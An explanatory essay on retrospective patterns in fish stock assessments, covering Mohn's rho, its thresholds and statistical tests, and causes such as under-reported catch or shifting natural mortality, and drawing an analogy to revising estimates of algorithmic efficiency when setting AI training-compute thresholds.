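# Retrospective patterns in fish stock assessments and what persistent estimate revision implies for AI compute thresholds

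## Limits set from quantities that are estimated, not counted

A stock assessment is a statistical model that reconstructs a fish population's size over time from catches, surveys and biological data. Fisheries agencies use it to set catch limits. They rerun the model as new data arrive, and each rerun produces new estimates for past years as well as the latest one. For many stocks, the new estimates are repeatedly lower than the old ones, so catch limits that looked safe when managers set them turn out to have been too high. Fisheries scientists call it a retrospective pattern when estimates for the same past years change systematically in one direction.

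Some governments now regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers can count that computation fairly well, but how capable a model it produces depends on the efficiency of training algorithms. That efficiency improves from year to year, and researchers can only estimate it, usually in retrospect. A regulator who wants to keep a computation limit equally strict over time therefore relies, as a fisheries manager does, on an estimate that later data may revise.

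### What goes into an assessment and what comes out

Nobody can count the fish in a sea. *Stock Assessment 101* (Porch, 2023), a set of training workshop slides, quotes John Shepherd as saying that "Fish are just like trees, except they are invisible and they keep moving around". *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), a short account from NOAA Fisheries, the agency that manages fishing in US federal waters, groups the data used in assessments into abundance, biology and catch. Abundance data come mostly from research surveys, which sample the sea in the same way every year. Catch data come from observers, dockside monitors and logbooks. The work is expensive, and the agency completes about 200 assessments a year for more than 500 managed stocks.

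This section uses the whiting, a smaller relative of cod, in the Celtic Sea and western English Channel as its example. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments around the north-east Atlantic. Its public sheet on the stock, *Whiting (Merlangius merlangus) in divisions 7.b–c and 7.e–k* (2025), lists the inputs to the assessment: the commercial catch by age (including fish that crews throw back), an index that combines two research surveys, the share of fish that are mature at each age, and the natural mortality rate at each age.

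Natural mortality, M, is the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. Most assessments assume it, because nobody records the fish that die uncaught. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish, and the model has to estimate it. An age-structured model follows each cohort, meaning the fish born in one year, by a simple rule:

survivors after a year = fish at the start × e^−(F + M)

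In a cohort of 1,000 fish with a fishing mortality rate (F) of 0.4 and a natural mortality rate (M) of 0.2, 549 are alive after a year. The fleet caught about 301 of the 451 that died, because F is two-thirds of the total death rate. The model in effect does this calculation backwards. It adds the cohort's catches at every age to the natural deaths that M implies, and so finds how many fish must have been alive at the start. Survey data constrain the answer because the survey index equals the number of fish times a factor called catchability (q), which most models hold constant over the years. The computer then searches for the population history that best fits all the data. NOAA Fisheries' *Fish Stock Assessment 101* (2012) compares this fitting to how weather forecasters calibrate atmospheric models on many observations.

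The output is a table with one row per year. Its two main columns are F and the spawning stock biomass (SSB), the total weight of mature fish in the stock or, in some assessments, of mature females only.

### Why the last year is the weakest

The bottom row of that table matters most to managers and has the least evidence behind it. It covers the last year with data, which scientists call the terminal year. By then, a cohort born ten years earlier has passed through the surveys and catches many times. Most of its fish are dead, and many of them were recorded in the catch. But the youngest fish have appeared in the data only once or twice, often at a size that nets retain poorly. A small survey haul of them may mean that few were born or just that the tows were unlucky, and scientists can tell which only from later hauls.

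Whiting estimates are less certain for recent years because less evidence is available for those years. For fish born in 2015, the 95% interval in the 2025 assessment runs from 379 million to 588 million, so the top is about one and a half times the bottom. For fish born in 2024, it runs from 46 million to 214 million, a factor of more than four. The ICES range for fishing mortality (F) also widens, from 0.47–0.66 in 2015 to 0.25–1.12 in 2024. The 2024 range runs from well under the target rate for the stock to three times that rate.

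A 2020 ICES assessment uses data through 2019 to support a catch limit for 2021, so the limit depends on a forecast as well as the terminal estimate. For Pacific hake, a large fishery that the United States and Canada share, *Status of the Pacific Hake (whiting) stock in U.S. and Canadian waters* (2023) gives a median catch limit of 778,008 tonnes under the default rule, with a 95% interval of 301,205 to 2,136,434 tonnes.

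### From an estimate to a catch limit

Many managers prefer to use a harvest control rule, which fixes in advance how estimated stock size converts into a permitted catch or fishing rate, rather than debate each year how to respond to the estimate. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules* describes such a rule as the link between a stock's current status and the measures that control fishing.

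The ICES rule, which ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets out in full, needs two reference points. One is F_MSY, the fishing mortality that gives the highest long-term yield. The other is a trigger biomass, near the bottom of the range in which a well-managed stock should fluctuate. At or above the trigger, the advised F is F_MSY. Below it, the advised F shrinks in proportion:

F = F_MSY × SSB / trigger biomass

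For whiting, F_MSY is 0.375 and the trigger is 50,818 tonnes. The 2021 forecast of SSB in 2022 was 30,856 tonnes. The formula gives 0.375 × 30,856 / 50,818 = 0.228, and ICES converted that rate into its advice for 2022, a catch of no more than 4,452 tonnes.

By 2025, the estimate of SSB in 2022 had fallen to 16,678 tonnes. With that number the same formula gives an F of about 0.123, a little over half the rate that ICES advised. Even that is probably too high, because ICES advises zero catch if the stock would end the forecast below a danger level (36,571 tonnes for whiting) whatever the fishing rate. The 2021 forecast was just above that level, at 37,372 tonnes. A forecast starting from 16,678 tonnes would almost certainly have been below it, and ICES would have advised zero catch, as it has for every year from 2024 to 2026.

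### One year, several values

The estimate of 2022 biomass changed because each assessment refits the whole history. A new year of catches adds information on every cohort still alive, and so on how many of its members were alive in 2020 or 2022. A change in the estimate of q rescales the population in all years that the survey covers. Agencies also correct old data and change their models. A figure for biomass in 2020 therefore needs a publication date to identify it. Economists, who have the same problem with national accounts, call an estimate as it stood at a given date a vintage, and they keep each vintage to compare with later estimates of the same quantity.

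The three vintages below come from ICES's 2021 assessment of the whiting stock and its 2023 and 2025 whiting sheets.

| Vintage | SSB in 2005 (t) | SSB in 2020 (t) | SSB in 2022 (t) | F in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45,709 | 29,668 | 30,856 (forecast) | 0.41 |
| 2023 | 46,503 | 26,214 | 29,946 | 0.87 |
| 2025 | 45,380 | 23,387 | 16,678 | 0.86 |

The estimate for 2005 hardly changes, because those fish are long gone and the evidence on them is nearly complete. The estimate for 2020 falls by a fifth in four years, while the estimate of how hard the fleet fished that year doubles. The change for 2022 is the most troubling because it went beyond the stated uncertainty. In 2023 ICES gave a 95% interval of 23,230 to 38,603 tonnes for that year, and the estimate made two years later is well below that range.

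Part of the drop occurred because the United Kingdom revised its catch and sample data for 2021–2023, but ICES had already warned in 2023 that the assessment overestimated biomass. To separate the two effects, scientists distinguish historical patterns from within-model patterns. They find historical patterns by comparing the assessments published over the years, as in the table, and within-model patterns by rerunning a single model with the latest years of data removed. Legault (2009), in *Report of the Retrospective Working Group*, considered historical patterns more important to managers, because they bear on choices managers made, and within-model patterns a better guide to faults in the data or model. Scientists usually measure both kinds with a statistic called Mohn's rho.

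Results from one stock prove little about other stocks, and large revisions are not inevitable. Low commercial catch rates in 2023 and 2024 led to changes in the estimated scale of the recent Pacific halibut stock. The commission that manages halibut for the United States and Canada reported no such change in the 2025 assessment (IPHC, 2025).

### Training compute and what it buys

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, roughly a thousand such processors would take a year to complete 10^25 FLOP.

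A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model is regulated or prohibited. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter because more compute tends to produce more capable models, a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. They would base decisions about safeguards on closer tests of the models above the threshold. They concede that there is no standard method of measuring compute, but think the details are unimportant while the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year.

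So the compute side of the rule is close to a count, but the performance that a given count implies changes over time. Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so a level of performance that once took 10^25 FLOP later takes less. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and researchers report its growth as a factor per year or as a halving time. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated from 231 language models that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

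Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, efficiency grows eightfold in two years. A model trained on slightly less than 10^25 FLOP at the end of that period matches one that would have needed almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, but it still falls outside the rule. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, accepts that technical progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and calls for regulators to have the power to revise it quickly.

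Suppose a regulator lowers the threshold every two years to hold effective compute at its original level. On the central estimate, the new threshold should be 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after the first two years. If the halving time is 14 months, it should be about 3 × 10^24; if it is 5 months, about 3.6 × 10^23. The thresholds implied by the two ends of Epoch AI's interval already differ by a factor of more than eight, and counting operations more carefully would not narrow the gap. Setting the threshold requires an efficiency estimate, just as applying the ICES formula requires a value for SSB.

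There is also a case for raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and a regulator with that many models to examine may prefer a higher threshold. The projected increase comes from growth in spending on compute, which is a separate effect from more capable models falling below the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that better understanding could show some of the models in scope to be fairly harmless, and they leave open which direction a threshold should move. A regulator needs an efficiency estimate if it has decided to hold capability constant, or if it at least wants to know how much the capability corresponding to a fixed threshold has changed.

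### Which errors are dangerous

A catch limit is too loose when the assessment overestimates biomass. A compute threshold that a regulator lowers to offset progress is too loose when the estimate of efficiency growth is too low, because the regulator then lowers it by too little. The signs are opposite. In fisheries the harmful pattern is a series of downward revisions to biomass, and its counterpart in AI would be a series of upward revisions to the rate of efficiency growth. (Stated as a halving time, the sign flips again: the harmful error is a halving time that is too long.)

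Efficiency growth is also a rate, so an error in estimating it compounds for as long as the regulator relies on the estimate, unlike an error in estimating a level such as biomass. If the true halving time were 5 months and the regulator used 8, the threshold would be nearly twice as high as it should be after one year, three and a half times as high after two and twelve times as high after four.

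This arithmetic does not show whether efficiency estimates do drift in one direction. Fisheries scientists can look for such a drift in decades of repeated assessments, while the record for AI covers a few years.

Random error is easier to manage than error that consistently runs in one direction. If the errors in an annual estimate fall evenly on both sides of the truth, a limit that follows the estimate will be too strict in some years and too loose in others, and over time the two roughly cancel. A cautious manager can also set the limit below the central estimate. One-sided errors don't cancel, and they can leave even a cautious limit too loose. In an extreme case described by Legault, a manager picks a catch so low that the assessment puts the chance of exceeding the target fishing rate at 1%, but the fleet may still overfish because the entire range of estimated stock sizes lies above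 the true one.

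## Mohn's rho: measuring how far estimates are revised

To allow for one-sided error, a manager has to know its direction and size. Fisheries scientists noticed the problem long before they had a standard measure of it. The earliest case Legault cites is in a 1981 paper by Butterworth on pilchard, a kind of sardine, off south-west Africa.

Canadian scientists then found the same pattern in cod and haddock. In 1986 a government advisory committee set up a working group to examine how consistent its assessments of Atlantic stocks had been, and for several stocks the older assessments were more optimistic than the latest one. *Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments* (Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues, 1990) also describes an earlier review by Gascon of cod-like stocks on both sides of the Atlantic. In that review, 44 of the original estimates of fishing mortality were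 lower than the values later assessments settled on, and 6 were higher. An assessment that underestimates fishing mortality also overestimates biomass.

The working group could not trace these deviations to particular methods, because assessors at the time used too many different ones. At a workshop in Halifax in 1989, Sinclair and colleagues avoided this problem by using one automated method throughout. They redid the 1988 assessments of seven cod and haddock stocks, repeated each with progressively shorter data series, and divided every population estimate from the shorter series by the estimate from the full series. More than three-quarters of the ratios were above 1. For the terminal year they ranged from 0.3 to 3.9, and the middle half lay between 1.0 and 1.8. NAFO, the fisheries organisation for the north-west Atlantic, published the study in 1991.

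Parma wrote about the problem in Pacific halibut in 1993. In *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models*, Parma describes a halibut model, in use since the mid-1980s, that first overestimated biomass and then underestimated it. In 1999 Mohn, working with cod fishery data and simulated data, defined the statistic that scientists now call Mohn's rho.

### The calculation

The procedure needs only the current assessment model and its data:

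1. Fit the model to all the data, which run up to year Y. This is the full model.
2. Remove the last year of data and fit the same model again. Then remove the last two years, the last three, and so on, until there are n peels.
3. Take from each peel its estimate for its own terminal year.
4. Subtract the full model's estimate for that same year, and divide the result by the full model's estimate.
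5. Average the n relative differences.

In symbols, let X(y | Y) be the estimate for year y from data up to year Y. Then

ρ = (1/n) × Σ [X(y | y) − X(y | Y)] / X(y | Y), summed over y = Y − n, …, Y − 1

X is usually spawning stock biomass (SSB) or fishing mortality (F). For SSB, a positive rho means estimates are revised downward as data arrive. For F, a negative rho is more worrying because it means the fleet was fishing harder than the earlier estimates implied.

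In an invented example, a stock has data up to 2024, and the full model estimates 100 thousand tonnes for each year from 2019 to 2023.

| Years removed | Terminal year of the peel | Peel's estimate (thousand t) | Full model's estimate (thousand t) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 120 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2022 | 115 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2021 | 130 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2020 | 110 | 100 | 0.10 |
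| 5 | 2019 | 125 | 100 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1.0, and their mean is 0.20. On average, the terminal estimates were 20% higher than the full model's current estimates for the same years.

Mohn's original formula, as Legault reproduces it, sums the errors without dividing by n, which gives a rho of 1.0 for this stock. The sum grows with the number of peels even when the typical error stays the same. For example, seven peels that were each 20% too high would give 1.4. Rho is now usually defined as the mean, as in *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) and in Magnusson's *mohn*, the documentation of a function in ICES's software for the statistical language R. Anyone reading an older report has to check which version it uses.

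Legault's working group, which met at Woods Hole, also used a variant that it called the Woods Hole rho. It sums the relative differences over all the years in each peel, not only the terminal year. If the full model covers 30 years, five peels contain 135 annual estimates, of which 5 are terminal. Most of the extra terms are close to zero because estimates for the distant past barely change. The group found no analysis in which the choice between the two versions mattered.

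### How many peels

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document*, which a working group drafted in 2023 for fisheries that the US Atlantic states manage together, advises assessors to consider the species' lifespan and how the model works when choosing the number of peels. It lists five peels as the ICES standard and seven as the standard of the Northeast Fisheries Science Center, the federal laboratory that assesses New England stocks. The commission also notes that rho often stabilizes after five peels.

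Rho averages peels whose estimates have had different amounts of time to be revised, which the single number doesn't show. The full model has only one more year of data than the shortest peel, but five or seven more than the longest. In the study by Sinclair and colleagues, half of the estimates for older fish came within 10% of the reference value after three years, but estimates for the youngest fish took five or six years to get that close. The most recent peels have therefore gone through only part of their eventual revision. For the whiting stock from the previous section, the 2021 estimate of biomass in 2020 was 13% too high according to the 2023 assessment and 27% too high according to the 2025 one. Where revisions keep going in the same direction, rho probably understates how far the newest estimate will finally move.

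### Errors that cancel

A rho near zero can mean that the peels match the full model or that large errors cancel. Peels of 140, 60, 120, 80 and 100 against a full-model value of 100 give a rho of zero, although two of the five estimates were off by 40%. Legault would describe that assessment as noisy but free of a retrospective pattern, which is fair because the errors alternate. But rho can also be near zero when a model overestimates for a few years and then underestimates for a few, as the halibut model did. Its managers would have had estimates that were wrong in the same direction for several years in a row. This is one reason scientists plot the peels as well as calculating rho.

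Overestimates and underestimates also do not quite cancel. A peel with an estimate twice the full-model value contributes +1.0 and one with half that value contributes −0.5, so they average to a rho of +0.25 even though the errors are equal as ratios. The effect is negligible when errors are a few per cent, but very noisy data pushes rho up slightly even when nothing is wrong.

### Peels and published assessments

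Rho calculated from peels measures only the within-model pattern, while managers experience the historical one. When scientists peel a 2025 assessment back to 2020, they use the 2025 model and catch data that include corrections made by 2025, whereas managers in 2020 had estimates from an older model and uncorrected data.

The same formula works on published assessments. The estimate for whiting in 2020 was 29,668 tonnes in the 2021 assessment and 23,387 tonnes in the 2025 assessment, a relative difference of 0.27. For 2022, the estimate was 29,946 tonnes in the 2023 assessment and 16,678 tonnes in the 2025 assessment, a relative difference of 0.80. The mean is 0.53, but two values are far too few for a dependable rho. Peeling the 2025 model might well give a smaller number, because its peels would already contain the United Kingdom's revised catch data and the comparison would therefore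 miss any part of the drop caused by that revision.

The two measures differ more when the model changes. Parma observes that an assessment's reported variance is usually small compared with how much successive assessments disagree about the same year, especially when the method has changed in between. A within-model rho suits diagnosis because it deliberately excludes disagreement caused by changes of model.

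Mohn's rho can also make a recently repaired model look more reliable than it is. *A historical review of selectivity approaches and retrospective patterns in the Pacific halibut stock assessment* (Stewart and Martell, 2014) identifies three separate periods when the halibut assessment had a retrospective pattern. Each time, scientists reduced the pattern by changing the model's assumptions about selectivity, meaning how readily the fishing gear catches fish of different ages or sizes. After such a change, the new model's peels agree better, but the record of published estimates still contains all the old revisions. A manager deciding how far to trust next year's estimate has reason to look at both the peels and the published record.

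### How large a rho has to be

When Legault's group met in 2008, there was no accepted cut-off. Scientists judged plots of the peels by how many years departed from the full model in the same direction. Legault warns that judging by eye can mislead in either direction, particularly where the curve is steep in recent years. His stricter sign of a strong pattern is that the uncertainty ranges of different peels do not overlap. For yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, the group used a bootstrap, refitting the model to many artificial versions of the data to see how much the answer varied. The distributions of F for the same year no longer overlapped once the comparison spanned more than two years of peels.

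Chance alone can make revisions somewhat one-sided, and researchers have disagreed about how much. The Woods Hole group simulated populations that resembled summer flounder, added realistic random errors to the catches and surveys, and found that retrospective patterns were rare and never strong. Rajakaruna (2003), in a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, used similar inputs but found that random errors of realistic size were quite likely to produce the pattern. The results may differ partly because Rajakaruna looked for errors that form a trend instead of scattering, while the Woods Hole group paid attention to how strong the pattern was. Neighbouring peels share almost all their data, so a chance error in one survey can push several of them the same way. Short one-sided runs could therefore be common even if large ones are rare.

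Many assessors now judge rho by cut-offs from Hurtado-Ferro, Szuwalski and colleagues (2015), in *Looking in the rear-view mirror*. They simulated fish populations with different catch histories, in which selectivity, natural mortality or growth changed over time, and fitted assessment models that did not allow for the change. Because they had built the populations themselves, they could compare rho with and without a fault in the model. Rho was not always zero when the model was right, but it tended to be larger when the model was wrong. They therefore proposed that rho should lie between −0.15 and 0.20 for long-lived species and between −0.22 and 0.30 for short-lived ones.

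These ranges are nearly symmetric when read as ratios. An estimate 20% too high is about as far off as one 15% too low, since 1.20 × 0.85 is roughly 1. The invented stock above, with a rho of 0.20, would be exactly at the upper limit for long-lived fish and well within the range for short-lived fish.

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission adopted these ranges, with a maximum age of 15 years as the dividing line, after guidelines from ICES and the Northeast Fisheries Science Center led to opposite advice on its recent assessments. The commission calls a pattern major only if rho is out of range and the rho-corrected estimate falls outside the 90% confidence interval of the uncorrected estimate. If either criterion is not met, assessors consider other evidence, such as how many recent peels fall outside the full model's confidence interval.

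The commission's two worked examples show why the second criterion matters, since similar values of rho can be small relative to one assessment's uncertainty and large relative to another's. A species that lives about 30 years had an SSB rho of 0.203, which the document treats as within the limit of 0.20, and its corrected estimate stayed inside the interval. A species that lives nine years had a rho of 0.22, below its limit of 0.30, but its corrected estimate fell outside the interval.

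### Testing rho against chance

A fixed range does not account for how precise a particular assessment is. Miller and Legault (2017), in *Statistical behavior of retrospective patterns and their effects on estimation of stock and harvest status*, therefore estimated the variance of rho. They ran a simulation patterned on the Georges Bank yellowtail flounder assessment, in which a change in natural mortality caused the retrospective pattern, and used a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from the fitted model. The confidence intervals for rho contained the correct value about as often as they should, particularly near the 95% level.

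They also found that correcting the terminal estimate for rho generally helped more when the model was wrong than it hurt when the model was right. Checking the interval before deciding whether to correct worked no better than correcting every time.

Miller and Legault drew random errors only for the observations. Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, also let the fish population vary at random. They used SAM, a model in which fish numbers and fishing mortality change partly at random from year to year, and scientists must infer both from imperfect catch and survey data. Their null hypothesis is that the model fitted to the data before the last five years also generated the data from those five years.

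To find what values rho would take if that were true, they first draw a plausible population and fishing mortality for the year the five-year period starts. They use the model to simulate both forward five years, with its random variation, and generate artificial catches and surveys. Then they add these to the real data from earlier years, fit the model, peel it five times and calculate rho. They repeat this a thousand times and take the central 95% of the resulting rho values as the acceptance interval. A real rho outside this interval is evidence of a change that the model does not capture.

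The test's P value is the chance of a rho at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. The test was applied to two Norwegian cod stocks with very different amounts of data. Northeast Arctic cod has catch data from 1946 onwards and four surveys, while coastal cod north of 67°N has catch data from 1994 onwards and two surveys. The acceptance interval for spawning stock biomass (SSB) was narrower than the range of −0.15 to 0.20 for the Arctic stock and wider for the coastal stock. A rho near 0.20 could therefore be strong evidence of a fault in the Arctic assessment but ordinary noise in the coastal one. The actual rho values were unremarkable for both stocks.

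| P value for rho | Northeast Arctic cod | Norwegian coastal cod |
|---|---|---|
| SSB | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Fishing mortality | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Recruitment (young fish entering the stock) | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Breivik and colleagues also re-examined a decision about the Arctic stock. ICES reviewers had simplified the model's treatment of fishing mortality (F) because the plotted peels of an earlier version seemed to show a pattern. In that version, the estimates of F for all five years fell as data were added. The P value was 0.10, which Breivik and colleagues consider only a weak sign of a fault, although the revisions look serious when plotted.

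The test misses many faults, however, so a significant rho is much more informative than an insignificant one. To measure the test's power, they put known faults into the simulated five years. When natural mortality gradually rose to three times its assumed value, rho for SSB was significant in about 88% of runs for the Arctic stock and 97% for the coastal one. But in many of the cases where they drastically changed survey catchability or the share of the catch that fishers report, the test would probably have found nothing. Faults that altered only the amount of random variation, without pushing the estimates up or down, did not shift rho at all.

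### The true stock is not in the formula

Both numbers in each term of rho are estimates. Huynh and colleagues therefore avoid the common phrase "retrospective bias". In statistics, bias is measured against the true value, and nobody knows the true size of the stock. The full model's estimates are the standard only until the next assessment revises them.

Simulations, where the true values are known, show that this comparison can be badly misleading. Sinclair and colleagues simulated a fishery that reported half its catch. When it had done so from the beginning, the shorter runs agreed perfectly with the full one, which would give a rho of zero, but every estimate was half the true value. When the under-reporting began in year 11, the annual estimates were consistently above the later reference values, as in several of the real Canadian stocks. The early estimates were closer to the truth,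 even though rho would have been positive and would naturally be read as showing that they were too high and had since been corrected. Legault's group likewise found that revisions, whether upward or downward, can move estimates towards the true value or away from it, depending on what caused the revisions and when.

A model with a smaller rho is not necessarily better. Breivik and colleagues cite simulations by Szuwalski and others in which changes to a model reduced rho but increased the error in its reference points. Sinclair and colleagues had a similar problem with real data on cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. They could make the estimates for the oldest fish much more consistent by assuming that fishing killed those fish at only a quarter of the rate for other adults. But the revised model then implied many old cod that neither the research surveys nor the fishing fleet had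 found.

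## Why later data push biomass estimates in one direction

A retrospective pattern appears only if something changes over the years while the model holds it constant. An assessment can be wrong in every year and still show no pattern, as in the simulated fishery that always reported half its catch. Legault gives another example, in which the model assumes the wrong value of natural mortality (M). If the true M never changes, every estimate in the series is too high or too low by a similar proportion, and new data do not change that.

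*Bayesian stock assessment of Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska* shows how a constant error in natural mortality (M) affects biomass estimates. The assessment normally sets M at 0.25 a year. With M at 0.35, the biomass estimates rose in all years, and the forecast for 2013 rose by about 2,000 tonnes to 21,210. With M at 0.15, the estimates fell in all years, and the forecast dropped to 17,450 tonnes. The assessment also has a mild upward retrospective pattern, with a rho of −0.15, which a wrong but constant M would not explain.

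### How a change turns into a revision

Legault's group at Woods Hole simulated fish populations and changed one thing partway through. The group then assessed the results with virtual population analysis, which rebuilds each cohort from its reported catches and treats them as exact. In the terminal year most of the fish are still alive, so the estimate depends mostly on the survey index, which the model divides by catchability (q).

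The model estimates q, the ratio of the survey index to population size, from earlier years, using the population it has reconstructed from catches. If that ratio has since shifted, the model divides the newest survey result by an outdated q. Rajakaruna derived much the same explanation mathematically, showing that the error in a terminal estimate depends on how much the ratio of survey index to cohort size differs between earlier and later years.

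A hypothetical stock contains 100 million fish every year, F is 0.4, and the survey index is 100, so q is 1.

Suppose the fleet starts to report only half its catch, while the survey is unaffected. In the first assessment after the change, q still comes from years of full reporting, so the terminal estimate is 100 / 1 = 100, which is correct. Several years later, the fish from that year are dead, and the model rebuilds their number from catch data that are missing half the catch. The estimate for that year drops to 50, and the estimate of F rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The years after the change have a survey index of 100 and a rebuilt population of 50, a ratio of 2, so the average q gradually rises. But the average still includes the old years, so each new terminal estimate is above 50 and is later revised down.

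In the Woods Hole simulation, reported catch was 60% below actual catch from 1990 onwards. As data were added, estimates of spawning stock biomass (SSB) fell and estimates of fishing mortality (F) rose, which Legault calls the most common pattern in real assessments. Scientists also have reason to suspect missing catch, since some landings are illegal or unreported and it is easy to underestimate how many fish crews throw back. If catches were under-reported in the early years but complete later, SSB estimates are revised upwards instead. Over-reporting has the opposite effect in each case.

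A rise in natural mortality lowers the estimates in a different way. Suppose the true M of the invented stock doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the model keeps 0.2. The total death rate is now 0.8, which the model can estimate from how quickly a cohort's catches decline with age. Half of the fish that die are caught. In the model, however, natural deaths account for only 0.2 of the 0.8, so the fleet's share is three-quarters. The same catch then implies a smaller stock, and the model estimates 67 million fish where there were 100 million. Just after the change, the survey still gave an estimate of 100 million, so the revision is again downwards. If M falls, the revisions go upwards.

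Holding natural mortality (M) constant is a convenience. In *Time-varying natural mortality in fisheries stock assessment models*, Johnson, Monnahan and colleagues describe it as the typical assumption, but say that M is rarely constant in reality because it varies with predation, the environment, fishing history and the animals' physiology.

The remaining main cause is a change in survey catchability, q. If q doubles, the index for the invented stock rises to 200 while the population stays at 100 million. The model still divides the index by the old q of 1, so it estimates 200 million fish. As complete catch records for those fish come in, the estimate drops to 100 million. If q halves, the first estimate is 50 million and later data raise it. Legault's group simulated both cases, doubling or halving q for all surveys after 1990, and the revisions went in these directions.

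Catchability can change even if the survey vessel and its net stay the same. It rises, for example, if a larger share of the stock moves into the survey area. Many assessments also use commercial catch rates as an index, and a fleet that gets better at finding fish would raise catchability too.

### Closing part of the sea

Some changes do not fit neatly under catch, mortality or catchability. Legault's group simulated a species that stays in one place, as many shellfish do. Fishing was allowed everywhere for the first half of the series, and then part of the area closed. Young animals settled in both parts, but none moved between them. The survey covered both parts, while all the catch came from the open one.

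A retrospective pattern appeared because abundance grew rapidly in the closed area relative to the open area, while the model treated the two as a single uniform stock. The survey index rose relative to the part of the population represented in the catches, much as if catchability (q) had risen, so later data should lower the estimates. When the simulated animals could move between the areas, the pattern shrank or disappeared, depending on the set-up. This matters for managers because a protective closure could produce the pattern even if every catch and survey figure were accurate.

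### One-off changes and lasting ones

The shape of the retrospective pattern depends on how long a change lasts. In the Woods Hole simulations, a pulse, which affects one or very few years, produced errors in one direction and then the other. A shift, which starts in some year and persists, produced errors in only one direction.

The invented stock suggests why the sign flips. If q doubles for a single year, the terminal estimate for that year is far too high. The next year's index is normal, but the model now includes the odd year in its average q. That raises the average slightly above 1, so the next few terminal estimates are slightly below 100. Random errors in the data can easily hide this effect. A shift is easier to detect because it causes a stronger pattern that lasts much longer.

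When Legault's group projected a lasting change in catchability forwards, the retrospective pattern did not diminish as data accumulated under the new value, although one might expect the shift to stop mattering once the years after it outnumbered the years before. Patterns in New England stocks have also typically persisted for many years, but those for Georges Bank cod and summer flounder suddenly changed direction.

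### How much chance can explain

The summer flounder simulations described in the previous section tested whether a pattern can arise without any such change. The errors in those simulations were white noise, meaning that the error in one survey value was unrelated to the errors in all the others. Legault's group drew the catches with a sampling scheme like the real fishery's and ranked the simulated assessments by rho. Even the assessment at the 5th percentile had only a minor pattern, much weaker than the one in the actual summer flounder assessment. More noise did not produce strong patterns either. The group concluded that errors correlated over time are a more likely cause than random errors.

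Rajakaruna found that chance produces the pattern quite often, and attributes this to errors in successive terminal estimates behaving like a random walk. In a random walk, each value starts from the last one, and the series often looks like a trend. In Rajakaruna's simulations, the mean and median errors were also above zero, so runs of overestimates were more likely than runs of underestimates.

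### Towards the truth or away from it

The table shows which revisions bring the estimate closer to the invented stock's true size, which is always 100. The first estimate is made just after the change. The later estimate is for the same year but made after the fish alive in that year have died.

| What changes | First estimate | Later estimate | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true M is always 0.4, model uses 0.2) | 67 | 67 | None |
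| Reported share of catch falls from all to half | 100 | 50 | Down, away from the truth |
| Reported share of catch rises from half to all | 50 | 100 | Up, towards the truth |
| M rises from 0.2 to 0.4, model uses 0.2 | 100 | 67 | Down, away from the truth |
| M rises from 0.2 to 0.4, model uses 0.4 | 200 | 100 | Down, towards the truth |
| M falls from 0.4 to 0.2, model uses 0.4 | 100 | 200 | Up, away from the truth |
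| M falls from 0.4 to 0.2, model uses 0.2 | 67 | 100 | Up, towards the truth |
| Catchability doubles | 200 | 100 | Down, towards the truth |
| Catchability halves | 50 | 100 | Up, towards the truth |

These figures are far tidier than those from a real model, but the directions match what Legault reports. For natural mortality (M), the direction of revision depends only on whether the true M rose or fell. Whether the revised figures are better depends on which period the model's M fits. If it fits the early years, the early estimates are right and the recent ones move away from the true values. If it fits the recent years, the early estimates are wrong and later data do not correct them. Nobody knows the true M of a real stock, so we cannot tell from the direction of the pattern which part of the series to trust.

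Rajakaruna concluded from the case of growing under-reporting that a retrospective pattern may not always call for correction. In that case, a manager who lowered the biomass estimate would be lowering a figure that was roughly right. Under-reporting would still be a problem for the fishery, but the stock would be larger than the revised assessment implied.

### Why the cause is so hard to find

A manager who knew the cause of a retrospective pattern would know whether the true biomass was above or below the estimate. Legault's group tested several methods for finding the cause on simulated data, where they already knew what it was.

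One method makes small changes to each input, age by age and year by year, and maps which changes alter rho the most. Its inventors hoped that the map would show when the disturbance happened, and that comparing maps for catch, M and q would show the cause. In tests, the map depended only on the number of peels, and the method always identified survey catchability as the cause, whatever the real cause was. Mapping the effect on the model's fit to the data, instead of on rho, worked better. It could find the year of the change if the data had little noise, but still not the cause.

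Another method fits the model to a moving window of years, so that the early data no longer influence the late estimates, and plots the q from each window. A jump in q shows when the change occurred, but it can be hard to find in noisy data and, again, does not identify the source. The group found no method that could identify the source, even in simulated data with little or no noise. An ICES methods group had by then worked on the problem almost continuously since 1991 without solving it.

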